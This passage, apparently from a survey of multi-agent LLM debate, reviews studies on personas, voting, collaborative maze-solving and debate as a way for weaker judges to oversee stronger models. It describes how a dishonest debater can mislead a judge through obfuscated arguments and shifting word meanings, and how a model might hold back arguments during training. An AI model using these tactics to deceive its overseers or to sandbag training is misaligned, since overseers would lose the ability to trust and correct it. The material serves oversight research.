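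A prompt that adds no facts can still help a limited reasoner by making it search a different part of what it already knows. In the factoring example, giving the copies separate lists of primes did this, although the lists contained no hint of which prime divides 8051. A persona would help in the same way if it led each copy to try something the others had not.

### Personas

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested personas on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated for three rounds. The control was a majority vote among nine independent samples, the same number of responses as in the debate. The personas came from a list of 50 deliberately strange ones, including a Zen master who communicates in koans.

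To find the three personas that differed most for each model, the researchers scored all 19,600 possible trios and used the highest-scoring one. A trio's score is the determinant of the matrix of cosine similarities between the model's internal vectors for the personas. For two personas with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so near-duplicates with c = 0.99 score 0.02 and a pair with c = 0.5 scores 0.75. For three, it is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models, on 100 questions per test.

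| Test | One copy | Debate | Debate with personas | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 80.6% |

Giving the copies personas erased more than half of debate's gain over a single copy. Without personas, debate roughly matched the vote except on common-sense questions, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies had to read each other's work.

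Ferreira and colleagues found that near tie only after they fixed a problem with the context window. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the transcript filled the window, and the copies then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but rerunning the affected debates with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06. Other studies that found debate worse than voting may have the same problem.

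To test whether the variety of personas caused the loss of accuracy, they built 11 persona trios for each model, ranging from the most alike to the most different. The trio with the most similar personas did worst, losing 4.3 points on grade-school maths, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on common sense compared with debate without personas. Accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as the personas became more varied. More varied personas did not make the copies' first answers disagree more, so they did not broaden the search for answers.

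Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax" and suggest that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that some personas are just bad instructions for answering test questions. The loss varied by 21 points between personas, and the length of a persona's description explained under 9% of that variation. The most similar trios were made up of characters who judge everything by a single metric, so the ladder changed the content of the personas as well as their variety.

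Plainer personas did slightly better in *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026). For maths, the prompts told one copy to be a rigorous formalist, another to be a creative explorer, and the third to break problems into parts. Compared with debate among copies without personas, these prompts raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on four tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2 to 6.7 points, though the largest gain amounts to two more problems out of 30 in a maths competition.

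The two studies are compatible if stronger models handle personas better. Ferreira and colleagues found a smaller loss in more capable models. Their largest, Llama 4 Scout, beat its own nine-sample vote when it debated with varied personas, by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on common sense. The difference is six questions in total.

### Instructions to agree or disagree

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) had two debaters argue against each other in front of a judge because they were concerned that a model working alone soon settles on one line of thought. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) report in *Debate, Train, Evolve* that this arrangement outperformed GPT-4 on tricky arithmetic. In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat a set of independent samples only after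 careful tuning, which included adjusting how strongly the prompt urged agreement.

An instruction of this kind can change how fast copies revise their answers without changing their final accuracy. For example, telling copies to be stubborn might halve both the rate of corrections and the rate of losses. By the g/(g + l) rule given earlier, they would then reach the same final accuracy, but more slowly. To raise final accuracy, the prompt has to make copies better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

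Srivastava and colleagues found that, with ordinary prompts, copies often gave up correct answers for wrong ones that their peers stated confidently. In smaller models, the average rate of such deference exceeded 28%. Copies also tended to adopt longer explanations whether or not the logic held. The researchers tried a new prompt that told each copy to look for errors in its own reasoning and then criticise exactly two of its peers' solutions. A copy could change its answer only if it added a reasoning step that no copy had used before.

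Across six models, debate among three copies with this prompt averaged 64.1% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, compared with 57.6% for a single copy. A vote among three samples might have achieved much of the same gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the criticism contributed. The rule about new steps may also have a drawback, since a complete and correct solution needs no further steps.

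*When Order Matters* (2026) varied personality instead, prompting models to be more or less agreeable or extraverted in debates between a weaker and a stronger model. These prompts hardly affected how well a model did alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52.6% with no personality prompt, 52.1% when prompted to be highly agreeable and 53.5% when prompted to be disagreeable. If such prompts alter the result of a debate, they probably do so by changing how a model treats the other's answers.

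### Assigned answers and the effect of repetition

Designers usually assign debaters opposite answers when a judge will decide between them. Estornell and Liu (2024) used assigned answers in *Multi-LLM Debate* to test how strongly repetition sways a model. They picked a target answer at random and had some of 11 responses argue for it, asking again whenever a model failed to comply. The remaining responses gave another randomly chosen answer. A model that then read all 11 was more likely to give the target answer the more often it appeared, even though the number of repetitions was no evidence that the answer was correct.

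Estornell and Liu's theory resembles the model of Hu and colleagues, in which each response a copy reads multiplies the odds of a hidden concept. In the earlier example, one strong correct solution outweighed four weak wrong ones. Six wrong ones would have outweighed it, because together they multiply the odds in their favor by 64, while the correct solution multiplies the odds in its favor by only 50. Estornell and Liu prove more generally that as the number of responses pointing to one concept grows, that concept alone comes to determine what the model writes next, regardless of the question.

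They also prove that when all the debaters are identical, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of debaters grows, whether that concept is right or wrong.

A third theorem shows that average accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more debaters share the same misconception. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that come from some true concept, the model rates a false concept as the better explanation of the question. Copies of one model have the same weights, so under the same prompt they either all have the misconception or all lack it.

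Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages that copies read between rounds:

- Diversity pruning keeps the responses that differ most from one another.
- Quality pruning keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question.
- Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in a response and write a minimally corrected version.

The theoretical versions require distances between distributions over concepts, which nobody can compute, so the experiments used text embeddings. With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, all three changes together raised accuracy from 74% with ordinary debate to 79% on high-school MMLU questions, and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. The changes raised Llama 3's arithmetic accuracy by 15 points but lowered Mistral's by one.

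Refutation needs extra calls to the model, and the comparison doesn't include a vote that uses the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. A copy asked to refute a misconception may also share it. Some of the changes made debate worse when used alone. Diversity pruning can discard repeated right answers as easily as repeated wrong ones, a weakness it shares with Zhu and colleagues' varied starting answers.

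### Two copies with half a maze each

In all these experiments, the copies had the same facts. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) split the facts between them. Two copies of a model received the same maze with different cells hidden, about half in each version, so that the two versions together showed the whole maze. Each maze was a 6-by-6 grid with walls in about 30% of its cells and a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average.

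The copies then talked in ordinary language for up to 50 turns. They had to agree on every move and make only one move at a time. Nobody told them how to name cells or describe directions. Afterwards, another model extracted the route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the full maze.

Here the messages contain facts that the recipient could not work out by reasoning. If 30% of hidden cells are walls, a copy's uncertainty about one cell is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or about 0.88 bits. Messages about 18 hidden cells can therefore provide up to about 16 bits of information.

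The researchers tested 32 models. Each model first solved mazes alone with the complete map, and then alone with both partial maps in its prompt. The second condition tests whether a model can combine the two partial maps without having to communicate. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map. Roughly a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Almost all the models did worse when working with a copy of themselves than they had alone.

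The main score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The table shows selected results for pairs of identical models.

| Model | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
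| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini could solve these mazes alone, yet two copies of it almost never reached the goal. Its opening messages explained the map symbols but didn't propose a coordinate system or clearly state its position. o3 began with a coordinate system, its position, the cells it needed information about and a first move.

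Copies can misunderstand each other even though they share weights. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one wrote coordinates as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The mistake was hard to notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same under either reading.

Davidson and colleagues scored 53 pairings of models on how thoroughly they shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal. These scores had a correlation of 0.69 with success. Conversations that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those that went step by step. Both findings are correlational, and stronger models also planned ahead more often, so model strength may explain part of the difference.

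The gap between working alone and working with a copy has other possible causes. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, but a pair could not take back a move once both copies had agreed to it. The grader also misread some valid conversations. All of GPT-5's failures came from a coordinate format that it didn't recognise, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower when its copies split up to explore separately. Running out of space is an unlikely cause, since most conversations took 20 to 40 short messages.

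Pairs of different models show how much the opening matters. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Even a single opening message from o3 helped substantially when two copies of the weaker model continued the conversation. o3 had seen only half of the maze when it wrote that message, so it could not have given away the route. It mainly gave the copies a way to talk about the maze.

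### Different models at the same cost

A different model may have learned different facts and different mistakes. It may also be stronger at reasoning, so a better result doesn't by itself show that diversity helped.

In the maze study, a mixed pair usually scored no higher than its stronger model did with its own copy. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.86 when Gemini spoke first, above both models' scores with their own copies (0.48 and 0.76). Given the grading problem with Claude's copies, this is weak evidence that diversity helps. Some mixed pairs did worse than either model with its own copy. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.39 and 0.36 with their copies but only about 0.3 together. The odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between identical partners than in mixed pairs.

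Estornell and Liu's question-answering results follow a similar pattern. In all 12 of their comparisons, a team with three copies of each of two models scored lower in ordinary debate than six copies of whichever model did better. On arithmetic, a team of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 scored 76%, compared with 88% for six copies of GPT-3.5 and 33% for six copies of Llama 3. On other tests, the mixed team was often only a point or two behind the better single-model team.

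Ferreira and colleagues controlled best for compute. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine samples from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and the vote 89.4%. Teams with stronger members were more accurate. Teams of three strong models reached 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Mixed teams fell in between, in line with their members' strength.

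Mixed teams corrected themselves more often in debate, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. A vote over more samples still did slightly better overall. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points. Even though these cases were chosen because debate did well in them, the average gain was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from voting. Part of both gains must come from extra samples, because the best member answered only once.

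Wu and colleagues report much larger benefits. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% on a maths competition after debate, while a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.7%. They credit diversity between models, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have been better at competition maths. A fair test would also include three copies of each of those models, and a vote among the mixed team. Diversity can help in principle, since Komiyama and colleagues' mixture of two models had a higher voting ceiling than either model alone. In these studies, though, partner strength explains more of the gain than diversity does, and voting alone provides most of the benefit of diversity.

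### Whether a prompt is outside information

One objection to the classification above is that the person who writes the prompt may have information that the model lacks. This is sometimes true. For example, "The obvious answer is wrong" is evidence if the writer has seen the answer. A useful check is whether the writer would have written the same prompt if a different answer had been correct. If so, the prompt gives no evidence about which answer is correct. "You are a tax lawyer" passes this check because the writer only needed to know that the question was about tax, which is already clear from the question.

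Tuning can also bring in outside information, though less obviously. Suppose a designer tries eight sets of roles on a test and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends on the answer key, but with only eight options, it can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the key. Those bits can be very useful if they lead to a prompt that helps with every question. Wu and colleagues went further by training a program, with rewards for correct answers, to decide which peers each copy should read. With three identical copies of Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 40.0% to 50.7%. The copies had no new facts about the test questions, but the program had learned from known answers to other questions.

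Such information comes from the designer or the answer key, so the copies' exchange should not get credit for it. A single copy can often use it too. Bertalanič and Fortuna's longer prompt, for example, greatly improved Qwen's maths score without a second copy. To measure what an exchange adds, a researcher should compare it with one copy that has all the prompts and evidence. In the maze study, the single copy with both partial maps usually did better than two copies with one map each. Splitting the evidence makes sense mainly when one copy cannot have all of it, for example because a program's code is too long for one context or access rules keep some files apart.

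## Debate between copies before a judge who knows less

In the maze experiment, each copy had facts that the other lacked. In a debate before a judge, both copies usually have the same facts and the judge knows less than they do, so the judge can learn from the exchange even if neither copy does.

### What the judge can learn

The earlier zero-information result applies only to a reader who has the copies' whole input X and their weights W. A judge knows less than this, and K denotes what the judge knows, which might be the question but not the story it refers to. The transcript T then gives the judge information I(Y;T | K) about the answer Y, which need not be zero.

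Suppose the question is whether a character dies, and a judge who hasn't read the story thinks both answers equally likely. If one copy quotes the description of her funeral, and the judge can be sure the quotation is genuine, the judge gains one bit of information. The other copy gains nothing, because it has read the story too.

There is an upper limit on what the judge can gain. Once X and W are fixed, the transcript depends only on random draws, so the data processing inequality gives

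I(Y;T | K) ≤ I(Y;X,W | K).

The judge can learn at most what the copies' evidence and training contain about the answer. How much of that the judge learns depends on what the copies write and how much of it the judge can follow.

### Why the debaters are copies

A single adviser could give the judge the same information, but an adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out whatever counts against it. In this arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time in most experiments.

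Debate adds a second copy, which earns its reward if the judge chooses the opposite answer. If the first copy quotes the story selectively, the second gains by quoting the lines the first left out. The scheme requires that the copy with the better case can usually show the judge why its case is better, but not that either copy is honest.

A difference in skill between the debaters limits the judge's accuracy. Suppose a stronger and a weaker model debate many questions, each defending the right answer half the time, and the stronger one wins a share w of the debates, where w is more than 1/2. The stronger model has the right answer in only half the debates, so it must win at least a share w − 1/2 of all debates with the wrong answer. The judge is mistaken in each of those, so the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w.

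Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, rated models by how well they persuaded a judge. One version of GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and one version of GPT-3.5 was rated −60. Under their rating formula, the GPT-4-Turbo version would win 76% of debates between the two, or 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)). If each model argued for the correct answer half the time, the judge could then be right in at most 74% of debates. Two copies of one model would each win half the time, so the limit would be 100%.

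Copies also share knowledge of how a false argument works. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has discussed an inventor who claims that a box produces electricity forever and plugs in a device to prove it. The box contains a hidden battery, and the audience doesn't know enough physics to see why the demonstration proves little. An ordinary opponent might suspect a trick without knowing what it is, but a copy of the inventor with the same information should know about the battery and can tell the audience where to look.

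The argument assumes that the inventor is lying. If the inventor sincerely believes in the box, the copy does too, and it has no hidden battery to reveal. Shah accepts this limit and describes the aim as "the best answer given the AI's knowledge, not the true answer". A false belief that both copies hold is a systematic error, which debate cannot reliably remove. A copy told to argue the other side will still object, but it would also object to a true claim. Using a different model might help, but the debaters would be less evenly matched, and different models often share mistakes too.

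### When the judge lacks a text

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For each argument, the software generated 16 drafts and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. The judge saw the question and the debate but not the story.

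| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge had the same weights as the debaters and lacked only the story. When given the story, it scored 92.5%. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions with help from an adviser or a debate. Their unaided score seems to come from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is not exactly comparable with their aided scores. If errors are equally common in both directions, a human judge's verdict gave about 0.03 bits of information about the answer without help and 0.47 bits after a debate.

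A small replication gave similar results. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, with 40 questions and one draft of each argument. The judge's accuracy was 40% without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it read the story. With an adviser, the judge's accuracy was 97.5% when the adviser defended the right answer and 32.5% when the adviser defended the wrong one. These two figures average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%.

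#### Quotations and replies

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones for the judge. Without this check, a debater could have invented a different story. Irving and colleagues had anticipated the need for something like this, observing that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

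The model judge did worse when it saw only the arguments than when it saw both arguments and quotations, and it did best when it saw only the quotations. The judge therefore seems to have gained mostly from well-chosen quotations, and the arguments helped the copy defending the wrong answer more than its opponent.

The copies' replies to each other added little. Both copies wrote at the same time in each round, so in the first round neither had read anything by the other. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate either. The second copy mattered because it had a reason to show the judge different evidence, which it could do without reading its opponent's argument.

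Better debaters might use the later rounds more effectively. Khan and colleagues examined every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the copy with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a similar problem in 2023 experiments with human advisers.

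#### Copies and different models

Khan and colleagues first rated the persuasiveness of 20 debaters in a tournament where none faced a copy of itself. The debaters were built from four models with various ways of selecting or revising arguments. Each then debated a copy of itself on new questions, and the researchers measured how often the judge was right.

Judges were more accurate when the two copies were more persuasive, across three different judge models. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Persuasiveness probably helped in debate because debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for better debaters. The experiment did not test whether two copies inform a judge better than two different models of equal skill.

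Selecting from 16 drafts only approximates training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama model to debate. In a talk that covers this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose as the debaters got stronger, and that no version of consultancy showed a significant gain. The team also trained a better-calibrated judge, because the model judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies had sided with the adviser about 90% of the time. That bias may have exaggerated the harm done by persuasive advisers.

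### When the judge lacks reasoning ability

Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial handicap. Debate was originally meant to supervise systems that reason better than their judges, and a judge who can't follow a proof needs something other than quotations.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how debate could help. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose one debater claims there are 82,026. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to its total, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does a few additions and one test instead of about a million tests.

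They prove a general version of this result. A judge is efficient, in their sense, if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. With a single debater, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers have a short, easily checked proof. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

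Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of handicap. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets before judges of different strengths. Some sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In others, such as maths, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares judging a debate with answering alone. It omits one set of questions about images, where the difference was not significant.

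| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Because four judges were tested, a single result at p = 0.037 is weak evidence. Debate did beat consultancy on the text questions without a hidden passage, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. Neither method is needed if the judge would do just as well alone.

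The last row closely fits the zero-information argument. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself with no hidden text, it had the same question and weights as the copies, and debate made its answers less accurate overall. Debate improved its accuracy when the copies had a text that it lacked.

A weak judge may also fail to use information that is plainly in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and found that it had made a logical error in 11. Often the losing copy had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy, so the copies' replies added little, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

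#### When the copies' own answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues also compared debates in which the debaters' model had answered correctly when asked directly with debates in which it had answered incorrectly. One copy defended the model's answer, and the other defended the alternative. On text questions without a hidden passage, the model's direct answer was right 84% of the time.

The remaining 16% are the closest these experiments come to a false belief that both copies share. Judges did much better on these questions after a debate than after hearing only from an adviser who defended the model's answer. An assigned opponent can therefore sometimes argue well for a truth that the model would have denied. Some of these wrong answers were probably random errors, though, so the result is weaker evidence about systematic errors. Debate also made judges somewhat less likely to accept the model's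 answer when it was right.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far behind the best current models. A newer model might judge debates about reasoning much better. It would also do better without debate, so debate would have to beat a higher score to be useful.

### Flaws that neither copy can find

The game with the primes works only if the opponent can tell which half of the range contains the mistake. Real copies have limited computing power, and an argument can contain a mistake that neither copy can find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem emerged in 2020 from experiments in which people debated physics questions.

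Logic alone is enough to construct such an argument. Suppose F is false and both copies know it. The dishonest copy picks a statement A that neither copy can settle, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, the first if A is false. The honest copy knows that there is a mistake but can't say which claim is wrong. The dishonest copy can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, using new statements that neither copy can settle. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

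True conclusions sometimes need long arguments, so a judge who distrusts every long argument will distrust some sound ones. A dishonest opponent can always claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees that it is complicated, that any step checked is probably correct, and that the copies disagree about whether there is a flaw in the rest.

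Shared knowledge no longer helps the honest copy. In Shah's example, the inventor knew about the battery, so the inventor's copy did too. Here the dishonest copy doesn't know which of its claims is false, and neither does the honest copy.

### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, base their proposal on prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to avoid this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. In earlier protocols, a debater lost if it could not name the flaw in its opponent's argument. An estimator can express doubt without naming a flaw, and the rewards are meant to ensure that obfuscated arguments do not win. One model can play both roles in training, but the estimator may need more computing time than the prover. *Calibrating Conservatism for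 Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when such protocols stay sound despite obfuscated arguments.

One condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all of 1,024 independent steps to hold is unstable. It has a 36% probability of holding if each step has a probability of 0.999, and 90% if each has a probability of 0.9999. An estimator could hardly tell those two step probabilities apart, yet they lead to opposite conclusions. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, which makes it less useful but no less safe. Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet on how many important questions are stable.

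Their paper outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where a few mistakes would do little harm. The argument has four claims: training has made the agent good at the debate game, playing well means being mostly honest, retraining during use keeps the agent honest, and the remaining errors are tolerable. The researchers do not think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques.

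Two of the gaps that Buhl and colleagues describe apply to copies. The first is that the model might hold back during training. If neither copy ever tries a certain counterargument, training never rewards it, and the judge never hears it. Opposite rewards, which are meant to prevent this, can only strengthen arguments that a copy sometimes makes. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting the problem but no established method.

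The other gap is the judge's own mistakes. Random errors should average out over many debates, much as they do in voting. But if judges consistently fall for the same kind of argument, training will teach both copies to use it. Proposed remedies include better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block claims that people judge unreliably.

A judge who sees only the last small claim in a long debate can also miss an inconsistency elsewhere. A prover might use a term in one sense to defend one claim and in another to defend the next, so that each claim looks sound but together they don't support the conclusion. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

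## Cross-examining copies of a debater: the rules and the theory

When a debater uses a term in two senses, its opponent can ask which one it meant, but by then the debater can tell which answer helps its case. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) proposes instead putting the question to a copy of the debater from just after it used the term, which has not seen the rest of the debate.

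### Claims that change their meaning

The proposal came out of debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people who understood some physics argue about tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

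Free-form debates did not achieve this, even when clever judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones to gain time. The team therefore made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time. But short claims about unfamiliar concepts are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity.

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning protected the step under attack, and honest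 debaters couldn't reliably explain the switch to the judge within the length limit.

### The rules

In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. They then object to parts of each other's arguments, and each debater concedes or challenges the objections it receives. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which should concern something small enough to check.

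A debater may cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument:

1. It picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer, and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The software restores the author of that text as it was immediately after writing it.
3. This snapshot answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The transcript shows the judge the question, the answer and which debater the snapshot came from.

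The debater can ask the same question "a moderate number of times", for example ten, and choose which answer to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange the debater quotes.

### "Between 5 and 10"

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a small version of the prime-counting game described earlier. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. It says that five of them are no greater than 10, while its opponent says four, and the next round is about this disagreement. The dishonest debater gets five by counting three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, which would then be counted twice.

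| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Is "two primes" true? | Does 3 + 2 give the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than 5, up to 10 | 7 | No | Yes, if both counts are right |
| From 5 to 10, including 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 counts twice |

The honest debater asks what the phrase means in terms of <, > and =. The dishonest debater replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the count of two and quotes this answer, so the judge only has to look for primes among the numbers from 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater had included 5 in the range, the honest debater would have accepted the count and attacked the addition.

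An ordinary request for clarification would be enough in such a small case. Ambiguity is a more serious problem when an argument contains more vague terms than the debaters can define in a text the judge has time to read. With snapshots, a debater can wait until the debate reaches the term that matters, then question a copy of its opponent saved before it was clear that the term would matter.

### How being copies helps

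A snapshot has the debater's weights and the context the debater had when it made the claim, so its answer is a random draw from the answers the debater might have given at that moment. It has no facts that the current debater lacks. It is useful because its context doesn't show which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack.

One commenter on the proposal compared the problem to a guessing game in which a player has to think of a word and answer questions about it. The player can cheat by not choosing a word, or by repeatedly switching to another word that fits the answers so far. Asking an earlier version of the player for the word would expose this.

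A snapshot may still infer from the question which claim is being challenged, for example if it is asked "Does your count of two include the number 5?" But the honest debater writes the question and has good reason to word it neutrally.

All of this requires only that the software can copy the debater being questioned. The theory also relies on the two opponents being copies of each other. Barnes and colleagues argue that the honest debater then knows how its opponent's snapshot will answer or, if the answers vary, how often each will appear. It can then choose a line of attack without first asking about every detail.

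In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. If the usual answer is only the ice, the debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the usual answer includes the air, the debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If a snapshot's answer doesn't settle on either meaning, the debater can rephrase the question and, if the answers are still evasive, quote them to the judge.

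The team could not copy its human debaters, so it designed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round in question. The opponent commits to a meaning, and the debate continues from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

The other substitute uses teams of two. When a debater suspects that an opponent has changed a meaning, the opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then reads both answers and tries to pick the one from the person with less context. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. The researchers had not yet tested this design when a commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to lose should make a challenge.

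### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem to the complexity class NEXP. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a question of 100 characters might need a proof of about 2¹⁰⁰ lines, which no judge could read. The judge can ask what particular lines contain, but a dishonest debater can invent each line when asked and make it fit its earlier answers. To catch the debater, the judge needs some assurance that the answers come from a single proof that was fixed in advance.

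Police face a similar problem when a suspect invents a story during questioning, and one solution is to question two suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the mathematical counterpart in a 1991 paper. An efficient judge can verify answers to exactly the problems in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers that cannot communicate. With one prover, the judge is limited to problems in PSPACE.

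Snapshots replace the separate rooms, since a snapshot has no access to anything the debater said after it was taken. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes credited Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism from complexity theory, with suggesting snapshots. Barnes had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there would be far too many.

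#### A trillion steps

For example, suppose a program runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and its memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and supports it by describing the memory at the halfway point. Its opponent then has to say which half of the computation contains a mistake.

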